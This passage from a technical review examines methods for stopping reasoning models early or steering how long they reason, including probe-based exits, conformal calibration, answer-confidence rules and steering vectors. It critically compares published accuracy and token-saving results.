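for each, where p is the probe's probability that the answer is correct. A small s means that the probe recognised a safe stopping point. For an error level δ and n such scores, the standard cut-off q is the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, counting from the smallest. With 99 scores and an error level of 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.30, the system stops whenever 1 − p ≤ 0.30, which means at any probability of 0.70 or more.

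The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If a new safe cue comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cues, its score is equally likely to take any position when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore falls at or below the 95th smallest calibration score with a probability of at least 95%, so the system will recognise at least 95% of the safe stopping points.

Akgül and colleagues instead claim that at least 95% of the early answers will be correct. This does not follow, because the calculation leaves out the cues where the forced answer was wrong. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 new cues are safe and the system accepts 475 of them, or 95%, which satisfies the guarantee. If it also accepts 150 of the 500 unsafe cues, 24% of the accepted cues lead to wrong answers.

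The published formula also seems to differ from the rule the researchers ran. In one of their examples, the probe assigns 0.84 to the first cue and the model continues, because the calibration data have not yet ruled out either "correct" or "incorrect". The formula would have stopped the model there, since it requires only that "correct" still be possible. The formula also makes stopping easier at higher confidence settings, because a smaller δ selects a larger cut-off, but the reported results show fewer exits at higher settings.

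Both observations fit a threshold calibrated on the incorrect cues, where the system stops only if the probe's score would be unusual for an incorrect cue. With an error level of 5%, the system would stop at no more than about 5% of incorrect cues, but wrong answers could still make up more than 5% of all exits if most cues are incorrect.

### Many checks and new datasets

Both versions of the guarantee apply to a single cue, but a trace can contain many. In one LYNX example, the system makes 24 checks before stopping. If each of 24 unsafe cues had an independent 5% chance of triggering an exit, the chance of at least one wrong exit would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. Scores within a trace tend to be similar, so the true figure is probably lower, but the 5% limit does not apply to the whole trace. The cues also differ from those used for calibration. Calibration cues came from complete traces,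 but in use the system reaches a late cue only if it did not stop at an earlier one.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, had already addressed this problem by using a method called Learn-then-Test to calibrate the stopping decision instead of the individual probe scores. In the simplest form of this method, researchers run the complete stopping rule on the calibration questions and count how many questions it loses. They start with the strictest threshold and relax it step by step, as long as a statistical test rejects the possibility that the true loss exceeds the limit.

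Suppose the limit is 10% and there are 100 calibration questions. If the true loss were 10%, the probability of losing four or fewer questions would be 2.4%, and the probability of losing five or fewer would be 5.8%. At a 5% error level, the method therefore accepts a threshold only if it loses at most four questions. Each question counts once, however many checks its trace contains, so repeated checks do not weaken the guarantee.

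No version of the guarantee automatically covers a new dataset. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes similar calibration and test data, and that they gave up that similarity so that one probe could serve every benchmark. On AIME 2024, the guarantee failed by a wide margin. With a confidence setting of 70%, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered three of the 30 problems correctly and used 68% fewer tokens than without early exit. If 70% of the early answers had been correct, no more than four traces could have ended early. Ending four traces early could not have saved that many tokens, because traces were limited to about 13,000 tokens each and the 30 traces averaged over 12,000 without early exit, so most of the early exits must have produced wrong answers.

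Dong and colleagues tested the same problem systematically, with a rule based on features of forced answers instead of hidden states. They set a limit of 5% lost questions and applied rules calibrated on one benchmark to another. The loss exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs, and recalibrating on the new benchmark brought it below 5% in every pair. Wu and colleagues used hidden states and saved up to 60% of the reasoning tokens on new problems from the dataset they had trained on, but at most 20% on other datasets.

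### Savings and accuracy with LYNX

The table shows LYNX results at a confidence setting of 95%. Each cell gives accuracy without early exit, accuracy with it, and the share of tokens saved, in that order. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one.

| Dataset | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, temperature 0.6 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, temperature 0 | QwQ-32B, temperature 0.6 | QwQ-32B, temperature 0 |
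|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4 → 78.2 (30%) | 76.0 → 78.8 (39%) | 95.0 → 92.5 (33%) | 95.2 → 93.7 (26%) |
| MATH-500 | 81.8 → 80.0 (32%) | 68.0 → 76.2 (35%) | 91.0 → 87.8 (28%) | 91.0 → 90.8 (22%) |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0 → 70.0 (33%) | 52.5 → 62.5 (26%) | 90.0 → 85.0 (30%) | 90.0 → 82.5 (26%) |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 → 16.7 (18%) | 23.3 → 23.3 (3%) | 60.0 → 60.0 (33%) | 70.0 → 63.3 (19%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.2 → 42.4 (8%) | 40.5 → 40.4 (11%) | 85.0 → 85.2 (31%) | 84.6 → 84.9 (25%) |

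The most prominent claim in Akgül and colleagues' abstract is that early exit raises accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 12 points. Accuracy rises from 68.0% to 76.2%, which is 8.2 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. The gain appears only at temperature 0, where the small model does unusually badly. At temperature 0.6, the same model reaches 81.8% without early exit, so changing the temperature helps more than the probe does.

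Stopping early usually lowers QwQ-32B's accuracy on mathematics somewhat. The drop of 3.2 points on MATH-500 at temperature 0.6 is 16 problems. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems and AIME 2024 has 30, so a change of two problems on either benchmark means little. The results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, are encouraging because the probe was trained only on mathematics. But the small model answers so few of these questions correctly that stopping early can't lower its accuracy much.

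A third model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, improved from 65.0% to 85.5% on GSM8K with 92% fewer tokens. Without early exit, its traces averaged 12,965 tokens against a limit of 13,000, so nearly all ran until the limit, and many never gave a final answer. Early exit corrected this failure to finish, but forcing an answer at a fixed token limit might have corrected it too.

### More checkpoints and stricter labels

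*BLADE* (2026) checks at the end of each sentence as well as at cue words, because checking only at cue words misses stopping points in ordinary sentences. A label based on one forced answer depends partly on luck, so for training, Fu, Peng and colleagues took 16 forced answers at every checkpoint and kept the checkpoint only if all 16 were correct or all 16 were wrong.

If a prefix leads to the right answer 70% of the time, a label based on a single forced answer will be "safe" 70% of the time. The chance that 16 independent answers are all correct is only 0.3%, so BLADE almost always discards such a prefix. The probe is therefore almost never trained on borderline cases, although it has to classify them in use. This seems to do little harm, since the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.883 on unanimous validation cases and 0.871 on the full validation set.

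However, the stricter labels alone helped little. When Fu and colleagues used them to retrain a LYNX-style probe, Qwen3-8B kept the same average accuracy with 2% fewer tokens, while Qwen3-4B became slightly less accurate and used slightly more tokens.

To choose which layers to read, they trained a large probe on all layers, then searched for four layers that could reproduce its predictions. They repeated the search from different random starting points and kept the four layers that came up most often. For Qwen3-8B, these were layers 15, 19, 31 and 35, counting from 0. Ten searches gave very different sets. On average, two sets shared 12% of the layers that appeared in either, compared with about 7% if each search picked four of the 36 layers at random. The AUROC hardly changed between sets, so information about correctness appears to be spread across much of the model.

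Using several layers improved accuracy more than choosing the best ones. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached 71.6% accuracy with a probe on the final layer alone, 74.6% with random sets of four layers, and 75.2% with the selected four, while generating similar numbers of tokens.

BLADE stops immediately if the probe accepts a checkpoint at an expression of doubt, but at sentence ends it requires two acceptances in a row. Scalena and colleagues used a similar rule for detecting a settled answer. Sentence ends are much more frequent than expressions of doubt, so they offer more chances for a false alarm. If the probe had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each of 40 sentence ends, 87% of traces would contain at least one false alarm, but only about 9% would contain two in a row. Consecutive scores are usually similar, so the real benefit of requiring two acceptances is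 smaller. On MATH-500, BLADE's rule still gave higher accuracy for a given number of tokens than stopping at the first acceptance at either type of checkpoint.

The next table gives BLADE's results in the same format as the previous one.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3 → 93.7 (57%) | 85.3 → 92.4 (51%) |
| MATH-500 | 89.8 → 85.6 (44%) | 92.0 → 86.9 (33%) |
| AMC 2023 | 88.7 → 87.5 (28%) | 91.4 → 88.9 (37%) |
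| AIME 2024 | 61.4 → 60.5 (21%) | 58.3 → 57.7 (5%) |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 → 52.2 (15%) | 52.2 → 52.5 (13%) |
| Average | 76.8 → 75.2 (24.8%) | 75.8 → 75.6 (15.8%) |

The rows for single benchmarks show better results than a user should expect, because Fu and colleagues tried four threshold settings and report, for each benchmark, the one with the best combined score for accuracy and tokens on the test questions. The averages cover all four settings. The thresholds also came from a tenth of the questions in the same five benchmarks, so the results do not test transfer to new datasets.

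Early exit lowers scores on MATH-500 by 4 to 5 points, which is not visible in the averages. For Qwen3-4B, a 7-point gain on GSM8K offsets this loss. Without GSM8K, the model's average score falls from 73.5% to 71.5% with early exit. A gain that large on simple word problems may have more to do with how the model presents its final answer than with overthinking.

Whether BLADE improves on LYNX depends on how much accuracy a user will give up to save tokens. In Fu and colleagues' own comparison on Qwen3-8B, a LYNX-style probe with single-answer labels saved 15% of the tokens and averaged 76.2% accuracy, while BLADE saved 25% and averaged 75.2%.

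### Whether models fail to use what they encode

Zhang and colleagues claim that reasoning models fail to use information they encode. Their evidence is a stopping experiment, which shows only that an external rule fitted to labelled examples can stop one model earlier than the model would stop on its own, with little or no loss of accuracy.

The rule works largely because the probe's training labels determined which combination of hidden-state values it reads. The model itself may never compute that combination.

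The rule could save tokens even if the probe recognised only whether a problem is easy, not whether an answer is correct. Such a probe would give every answer to an easy problem a high score, so the system would stop at the first answer on easy problems and continue for longer on hard ones. This would probably beat a fixed cut-off, which treats all problems alike. A better comparison would use a difficulty estimate made from the prompt to set the number of intermediate answers for each problem.

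Calling the extra reasoning a failure also assumes that training gave the model a reason to stop. R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned to reason by imitating traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written. In this kind of training, the penalty for each token is −log of the probability that the model gave it. If DeepSeek-R1 continued after 80% of its correct answers, a model that continues with probability r has an average penalty of

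−0.8 · log r − 0.2 · log(1 − r),

which is lowest at r = 0.8. Even a model with perfect information about correctness would do best in training by continuing just as often as DeepSeek-R1 did.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reward stopping early either. If the reward depends only on the final answer, extra tokens don't lower it, so checking is worthwhile even if it only occasionally finds a mistake. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues ran their stopping experiment only on the distilled model.

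Models can learn to write less when training rewards it. Dong and colleagues describe AdaptThink, which uses reinforcement learning to teach distilled DeepSeek models to skip the reasoning on easy questions. The models can do this based on how hard a question looks, without any information about intermediate answers. A closer test would reward a model for stopping at a correct intermediate answer, then measure whether it learns to stop where a probe trained beforehand would have stopped it.

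## Probe-based stopping compared with rules that read the text

A hidden-state probe needs labelled training examples and access to the model's internals, but some stopping rules need neither. Some of these rules make the model answer partway through its reasoning, then examine that answer or its token probabilities. Another has the model rate its own reasoning, and the simplest rule stops every trace at the same length. If such a rule saves as many tokens as a probe at the same accuracy, a developer has little reason to read hidden states.

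### Confidence in a forced answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced DEER, which looks for transition words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". When the model writes one, the system replaces it with a prompt for the final answer. It then computes the confidence of the resulting answer, which has n tokens, as

C = (m_1 · m_2 · … · m_n)^(1/n),

where m_i is the highest probability that the model gives to any token at position i. If C is above 0.95, the reasoning ends and the model writes its final response. Otherwise the system discards the forced answer and the model continues its trace.

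For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80, C is 0.92, so the model continues. The nth root puts short and long answers on the same scale, but it can hide a single low-probability token. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.60, C is just over 0.95 and the model stops, even though the tenth token could easily be wrong.

On five mathematics and science benchmarks, DEER shortened Qwen3-14B's output by 43% and raised its average accuracy from 82.8% to 83.7%. It shortened QwQ-32B's output by 19% and raised its average accuracy from 82.6% to 84.0%.

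### The model's rating of its own reasoning

A model can be confident in a wrong answer, so for Qwen3 models, DEER also requires the model to produce its end-of-reasoning marker right after the forced answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the confidence and marker conditions separately on MATH-500. Stopping on confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy, and stopping on the marker alone did better.

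Their own method, DTSR, has the model judge its reasoning instead of forcing an answer. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", the system copies the question and the reasoning so far into a new prompt and has the model score from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. The system skips this check if the model has written fewer than 64 tokens since the last one, and it ends the reasoning only at a score of 100. In one example, the first check gave 75 and the fourth gave 100. The method also works for programs and open-ended questions because it does not need to extract a short answer.

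DTSR shortened the output of three Qwen3 models by 29% to 35% on five benchmarks, while average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. With thresholds below 100, the models stopped too early and were less accurate. The maximum is 100, so a developer who needs higher accuracy cannot set a stricter threshold.

Xiang and colleagues also tried asking for the score inside the trace instead of in a separate prompt. With Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, this gave 94.2% accuracy with 3,254 tokens, compared with 95.0% and 2,247 tokens for the separate prompt. They conclude that models assess reasoning better when they read it as someone else's work. The accuracies differ by only four problems out of 500, so the evidence for this is mostly the difference in length. Xiang and colleagues compared DTSR with DEER, but not with a hidden-state probe.

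### Agreement between forced answers

Dynasor stops when successive forced answers agree. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, force an answer at regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, and discard it before the reasoning resumes. After the kth answer y_k, they compute the share of the last w answers that match it:

C_k = (number of answers among the last w that equal y_k) / w.

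If the last three answers are 12, 15 and 15, C_k is 2/3. If the next answer is also 15, C_k rises to 1, and a rule that requires full agreement stops the reasoning. The system ignores forced answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm". Fu and colleagues argue that a stable answer justifies stopping whether or not it is correct, because more reasoning is unlikely to change it.

Mo and colleagues tested this assumption on complete traces. In all but 23 of 1,500 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, three consecutive forced answers agreed at some point. The first such answer was correct only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for complete traces. Successive forced answers depend on nearly the same reasoning, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent attempts.

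A forced answer can also be a placeholder, because the model must give one even if it has not reached a result. In a separate set of 134 wrong stops, two annotators judged that the model had settled on a wrong answer in only 25%. In 57% it had not yet settled on any answer, and the other 19% were errors caused by the answer format.

Requiring more agreement reduces these errors, but it also delays the stop. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule on two models and three mathematics benchmarks. They had set three targets in advance, ranging from losing at most 1 point of accuracy while saving at least 10% of the tokens to losing at most 3.5 points while saving at least 30%. No version of the rule met any of these targets, but a variant of DEER met all three. At the setting chosen for the strictest target, the variant lost 0.3 points and saved 28% of the tokens. With a higher confidence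 threshold, it saved 21% with no loss of accuracy.

This result depends partly on the averaging method, which gave every combination of model, benchmark and random seed equal weight, so six AIME problems counted as much as 100 MATH-500 problems. With this weighting, the best rule that lost at most 1 point saved 0.2% of the tokens. When every problem counted equally, the best saved 9.1%, just short of the 10% target. Agreement therefore seems to be a weak but not useless signal.

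They also separated the signal from where the system reads it. The table shows the largest saving for a loss of at most 1 point, on nearly the same problems.

| Signal | Read at fixed intervals | Read at transition words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between forced answers | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence in a forced answer | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Confidence is better than agreement in both columns, and transition words are better than fixed intervals in both rows. Transition words do better partly because fixed intervals require more forced answers, but confidence still saved more at transition words when forced answers were not counted (30.4% against 21.5%).

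### A probe, a fixed budget and an answer-based rule

A fixed budget cuts every trace after the same number of tokens and forces an answer. It needs no signal, so it is a natural baseline, but many studies omit it. Yang and colleagues tested a budget stated only in the prompt, and models often ignored it. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-14B wrote 11,573 tokens with a stated budget and 10,859 without one. This test does not show how DEER would compare with an enforced cut-off.

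Dong and colleagues compared an enforced budget, a linear probe and a rule based on forced answers as ways to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning early. All three were limited to at most 5% lost questions, meaning questions the model answers correctly with full reasoning but not when stopped early.

The probe is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state at the latest token. The system applies it at up to 14 fixed checkpoints between 0 and 12,288 tokens and makes the model answer only once, when it stops. The answer-based rule makes the model answer at every checkpoint. Its logistic regression uses eight features, including the number of tokens so far, the confidence of the answer, how often the answer has recurred, and how often words such as "wait" appear in the trace. The researchers trained both to predict whether stopping would make the model get the question wrong, then averaged the savings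 from stopping early over 50 random splits of the problems into calibration and test sets.

| Rule | MATH-500 | MATH-500, input charged | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro, input charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 14.1% | 9.5% | 18.9% | 14.7% |
| Fixed budget | 13.7% | 7.1% | 31.1% | 22.5% |
| Answer-based rule | 25.2% | 0% | 26.0% | 0% |

In the columns without a charge, which assume that the server reuses its earlier computations, the probe saves no more than a fixed budget on MATH-500 and less than both alternatives on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The differences varied a lot between divisions. On MMLU-Pro, the probe saved an average of 12.2 points less than the fixed budget, but the middle 95% of the results ranged from 23.8 points less to 1.3 points more.

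The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro because full reasoning gets 24% of the questions wrong. Under this measure, forcing an early answer on those questions can gain a correct answer but cannot lose one, and the fixed budget shortens every such trace that exceeds it. These traces account for 12.3 of the 31.1 points the budget saves.

Dong and colleagues caution that they tested only one linear classifier on one model and two tasks, and that a better method of reading hidden states might do better. Their probe was weak, with an AUROC of 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. BLADE's probe on the same model reached 0.87, but it predicted a different label, whether a forced answer was correct. The point at which hidden states are read may also matter. A fixed checkpoint often falls in the middle of a calculation, whereas LYNX and BLADE read hidden states at words of doubt or the ends of sentences.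 Mo and colleagues' results suggest that confidence is more useful at such points, and the same could be true of hidden states.

Single signals read from forced answers did poorly under the same limit. A procedure that chose among confidence, entropy, agreement and sudden rises in confidence saved less than a fixed budget in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A signal that is sometimes high for a wrong answer needs a strict threshold to stay within the limit, and a strict threshold stops few traces early. The answer-based rule did better than its separate parts because it combined them, but it still saved an average of only 22.7% across the 15 combinations, compared with 20.5% for the fixed budget.

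### What it costs to force an answer

The table's "input charged" columns include the text that the model must read again. Dong and colleagues calculate the cost of a question as

cost = B + A + pR,

where B is the number of reasoning tokens, A the number of tokens in the forced answers, and R the number of input tokens the model reads again to give those answers and resume its reasoning. The price p is the cost of an input token relative to an output token. It is 0 if the server can reuse all its earlier computations, about 0.025 with a typical discount for stored input, and about 0.25 without one.

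Suppose the question has 100 tokens, each forced answer has 5, and a rule forces answers after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens, then stops. The seven requests use 3,772 input tokens, and resuming six times uses another 2,648. At p = 0.25, the total cost is 1,024 + 35 + 1,605 = 2,664, more than letting the model finish a 2,500-token trace. A probe that stops at the same point needs only one forced answer, so it costs 1,024 + 5 + 281 = 1,310. The answer-based rule therefore saves nothing in the charged columns, where the system lets the model finish its reasoning instead.

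The probe's advantage at this price may have little practical value, because companies that charge for repeated input usually don't provide hidden states. Someone who runs the model on their own server can use a probe, but reading the input again takes much less time than these prices imply. When Dong and colleagues stopped their server from reusing earlier computations, the answer-based rule took only 4% more time per generated token than full reasoning on MATH-500 and 2% more on MMLU-Pro. The rule can also force answers at two checkpoints instead of 14, in which case it saved more than the fixed budget on MATH-500 up to a price of about 0.19.

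The savings also depend on how many tokens are counted for each forced answer. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the answer-based rule saved 45.7% of tokens and the fixed budget saved 34.1% when each forced answer ended at the first line break. When every forced answer was counted as the maximum of 48 tokens, the answer-based rule saved 23.8% and the fixed budget saved 33.1%.

Mo and colleagues count the tokens of discarded answers but not the repeated input. With B now standing for the length of the full trace, s for the stopping point and a for the tokens spent on forced answers, they define

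net saving = (B − s − a) / B.

If a trace of 4,000 tokens stops at 3,000 after 40 forced answers of 10 tokens each, the text is 25% shorter but the net saving is 15%. Ignoring the tokens in forced answers would have raised the agreement rules' best saving, with a loss of at most 1 point of accuracy, only from 0.2% to 2.1%. The savings figures also leave out the repeated input, which is much larger. When answers were forced at fixed intervals, it came to between 11 and 53 times the number of tokens in the full traces, compared with about 4 times for DEER.

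### Choosing whether to reason at all

A system can also use the same signals to decide whether to skip the reasoning entirely. Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Zero-Step Thinking* on distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. To skip the reasoning, the system inserts an empty trace, or a short sentence stating that the reasoning is finished, and lets the model answer. The rules use signals measured at this point, before the model has written any reasoning.

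Their probe follows Zhang and colleagues' design for judging intermediate answers, but here there is no intermediate answer, so in practice it has to estimate difficulty from the prompt. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the share of tokens saved in brackets.

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 92.3 | 93.0 | 40.0 | 47.5 |
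| Never reason | 87.6 (84%) | 78.0 (81%) | 26.7 (91%) | 19.2 (92%) |
| Probe | 91.6 (17%) | 92.2 (4%) | 46.7 (27%) | 47.0 (3%) |
| DEER's confidence | 92.6 (13%) | 93.2 (5%) | 40.0 (3%) | 47.0 (2%) |
| Entropy of the forced answer | 92.2 (11%) | 92.6 (6%) | 40.0 (15%) | 48.0 (21%) |

These savings are calculated from the published token counts. For the probe on MATH-500, Tan and colleagues report a saving of 27.5%, but the counts fall from 4,100 to 3,950 tokens, or about 4%.

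No rule is always best. The probe's gain on AIME 2025 is at most two problems, and most of the other differences in accuracy are below one point. The researchers also chose the thresholds for these three rules by hand after seeing the results, so the rules will probably perform somewhat worse in actual use. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe sometimes did worse than choosing at random. For the largest model the choice hardly mattered, because it often reasoned even when told not to. On AIME 2025 it wrote 13,933 tokens when told to skip the reasoning and 11,155 when allowed to reason.

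Rules based on the model's written judgement were less reliable. One of them classified every question as needing reasoning. Tan and colleagues conclude that internal states are more informative than language, but they count token probabilities as internal states. DEER's confidence and entropy use only those probabilities and did about as well as the probe. The comparison therefore supports using numerical signals over written ones, but it does not show that hidden states are better than output probabilities.

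### Why published savings are hard to compare

The same method can give very different results on the same model from one study to another. The table compares DEER's results with Qwen3-14B in the original study and in the later study that introduced DTSR. Each cell gives accuracy without early exit, accuracy with it, and the share of tokens saved.

| Benchmark | Original DEER study | DTSR study |
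|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1 → 95.3 (59%) | 96.2 → 95.3 (46%) |
| MATH-500 | 93.8 → 94.0 (32%) | 95.4 → 94.4 (42%) |
| AMC 2023 | 95.0 → 95.0 (33%) | 97.5 → 97.5 (31%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 60.1 → 57.6 (61%) | 65.7 → 62.6 (5%) |

Results for agreement rules vary even more. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Dynasor that stops after three matching answers. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it used 16% fewer tokens and raised average accuracy by 4 points. Mo and colleagues ran Dynasor's published code settings on the same model, also requiring three matching answers, and it used 77% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 56 points. The benchmarks differed, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The spacing of the answers could explain much of it, because three answers 64 tokens apart cover far less reasoning than three answers several hundred tokens apart.

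A stopping rule can look better when the model's score with full reasoning is unusually low. In the original DEER study, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 23.7% on GPQA-Diamond with full reasoning, below the 25% expected from guessing, and DEER raised this to 31.3%. Tan and colleagues measured 47.5% for the same model with full reasoning. Much of DEER's gain may therefore come from full-reasoning traces that failed to produce a usable answer.

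Token limits and thresholds also differ. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran DEER with a confidence threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.95 and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In the original study, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on AIME 2024 averaged 13,765 tokens, so a limit of 8,000 would cut off many of them regardless of the stopping rule. Probe thresholds do not carry over between models either. *TERMINATOR* (2026) retrained the probes from *Thought calibration* on four models and found that the Qwen3 models needed lower thresholds than the Ministral models because the Qwen3 probes gave lower scores.

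Which method is better can also depend on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. In Dong and colleagues' study, as the limit on lost questions rose from 5% to 20%, the better choice switched between a fixed budget and the answer-based rule at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations. With Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, the answer-based rule saved 14.3 points less than the fixed budget at the 5% limit and 2.0 points more at 20%. LYNX, BLADE and Zhang and colleagues' stopping rule all lose different amounts of accuracy, so ranking them by tokens saved would favour whichever loses the most accuracy.

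Findings on response time also differ. Yang and colleagues found that DEER reduced response times by 28% to 40%. Xiang and colleagues found that it increased the average on MATH-500 from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, although it shortened the output by 42%. They attribute the increase partly to an implementation that waits for a whole group of questions to reach a checkpoint before evaluating any of them, a delay that token counts don't measure.

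## Steering the length of a reasoning trace

Steering changes the hidden states while the model is writing, so it can make the reasoning itself shorter or longer, whereas a stopping rule only ends the trace. Steering can also provide causal evidence, which probes and stopping rules cannot.

### Adding a vector during generation

Researchers usually build a steering vector from two groups of examples, such as hard and easy problems. They average the hidden states at one layer within each group and subtract one average from the other:

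r = m_hard − m_easy.

While the model generates text, they replace a hidden state h at that layer with

h′ = h + λr,

where λ is a strength they choose. A positive λ moves the state towards the hard group and a negative λ moves it towards the easy one. If m_hard = (2.0, 1.0) and m_easy = (1.2, 1.4), then r = (0.8, −0.4). With λ = 0.5, the state (1.0, 0.5) becomes (1.4, 0.3).

Steering along r shifts a linear probe's reading by a fixed amount, whatever the model does, because

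w·(h + λr) + b = (w·h + b) + λ(w·r).

Suppose a probe for trace length has w = (1,000, 500) and b = 2,000. It predicts 3,250 tokens for the original state and 3,550 for the steered one. The prediction would rise by these 300 tokens even if the vector had no effect on the rest of the model, because the probe is applied directly to the changed state. Only a change in the model's output is evidence that the model uses the information, and researchers still need to compare that change with the effect of random vectors of the same magnitude.

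### Predicting trace length from the prompt

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, combined a probe with steering to find out whether reasoning models set the length of a trace before they start writing it. Their probe is a linear regression on the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. They trained it on 90% of the MATH problems to predict the number of reasoning tokens and tested it on the rest.

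The correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 for distilled DeepSeek models of several sizes and for QwQ-32B, and was higher in later layers. The highlighted result was a correlation of 0.84, so the probe accounts for about 71% of the variation in length.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan how much to reason, but trace length could be predictable from the question even without a plan. Harder MATH problems have longer traces on average, so a probe that only detects difficulty would also predict length well. The study has no baseline that predicts length from the difficulty level or the words of the question.

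The researchers also propose using the probe to detect prompts that cause overthinking. They took 100 general questions and made a second version of each designed to provoke a long trace. The probe predicted longer traces for the second versions. But the changes are visible in the prompt, so a detector that uses only the text might work just as well.

### The direction from easy to hard problems

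For each MATH difficulty level from 2 to 5, Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for level 1 from the average for that level:

r_i = m_i − m_1.

Sheng and colleagues then compared the four vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarities were around 0.99 at the layer where their average was highest. The vectors also grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the additional reasoning tokens. Sheng and colleagues interpret this as a single direction whose strength sets the amount of reasoning.

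All four vectors are computed by subtracting the same average, which makes them more similar. If the five averages were independent random points in a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine between any two of the vectors would be about 0.5 instead of 0. It would be even higher if level 1 stood apart from the other levels, because all four vectors would then point away from it.

The growing lengths suggest this is not the whole explanation. If r_5 is three times as long as r_2 and their cosine is 0.99, the step from level 2 to level 5 points almost the same way as r_2 (cosine about 0.98). Comparing steps that share no average, such as level 2 to 3 and level 4 to 5, would show whether the directions agree without one.

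By construction, this vector is a direction of difficulty, but it also reflects everything else that differs between the levels, including the mix of subjects and the typical trace length. As further evidence of a link to length, Sheng and colleagues apply their length probe to the vector and get a positive prediction in most cases. But this prediction, w·r, is just the difference between the average predicted lengths for hard and easy problems, so it is positive for any probe that has learned that harder problems have longer traces.

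### Length and accuracy under steering

The steering experiment is much stronger evidence than the cosines. Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors at each layer, multiplied the average by a λ between −0.2 and 0.2, and added the result at every layer and token. On mathematics problems, negative values of λ generally shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy, but hardly changed the length of the final response after the reasoning.

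The table shows their results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that were not used to build the vector. Each cell gives the average number of tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | No steering | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 5,251 (22.3%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 7,876 (40.2%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15.4%) | 3,910 (23.2%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,927 (51.6%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
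| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17.4%) | 1,613 (19.1%) | 5,881 (55.8%) | 6,810 (59.8%) | 7,274 (54.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 7,368 (59.4%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 8,763 (60.2%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

The vector clearly affects length, since the strongest negative setting removed at least 85% of the tokens in the three distilled models. That setting also lowered all three models' accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.7% under it, compared with 19.2% on the same benchmark when Tan and colleagues had the model skip its reasoning. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore probably comes from steering disturbing the model, not from the shorter reasoning.

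Steering the 14-billion-parameter model in either direction shortened its traces, so steering was not a simple control for their length. At λ = 0.2, the model used 19% fewer tokens with almost the same accuracy.

A strength of 0.2 adds a fifth of the average difference between level 1 and the higher levels at each layer, and these additions accumulate. By the last layer of a 28-layer model, the total can exceed the natural difference between easy and hard problems, which might explain the damage.

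The experiment supports a causal link between the direction and trace length. But Sheng and colleagues added the vector at every token of the trace, so the results do not establish that the model plans ahead, with the hidden state at the end of the prompt determining the length. Steering only the prompt's hidden states, or replacing them with those from a harder problem, would test that directly. Sheng and colleagues also did not compare their vector with random vectors.

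### Small gains from longer traces

Moderate positive steering raised accuracy slightly. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 50.4% to 55.0%, and the other four models gained between 1.3 and 5.8 points. On MATH-500, no model gained more than 0.6 points.

The AIME figures come from eight attempts at each of 30 problems, or 240 samples. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain is 11 correct answers, from 121 to 132. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points, as large as the gain. The true error is smaller, because a model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never.

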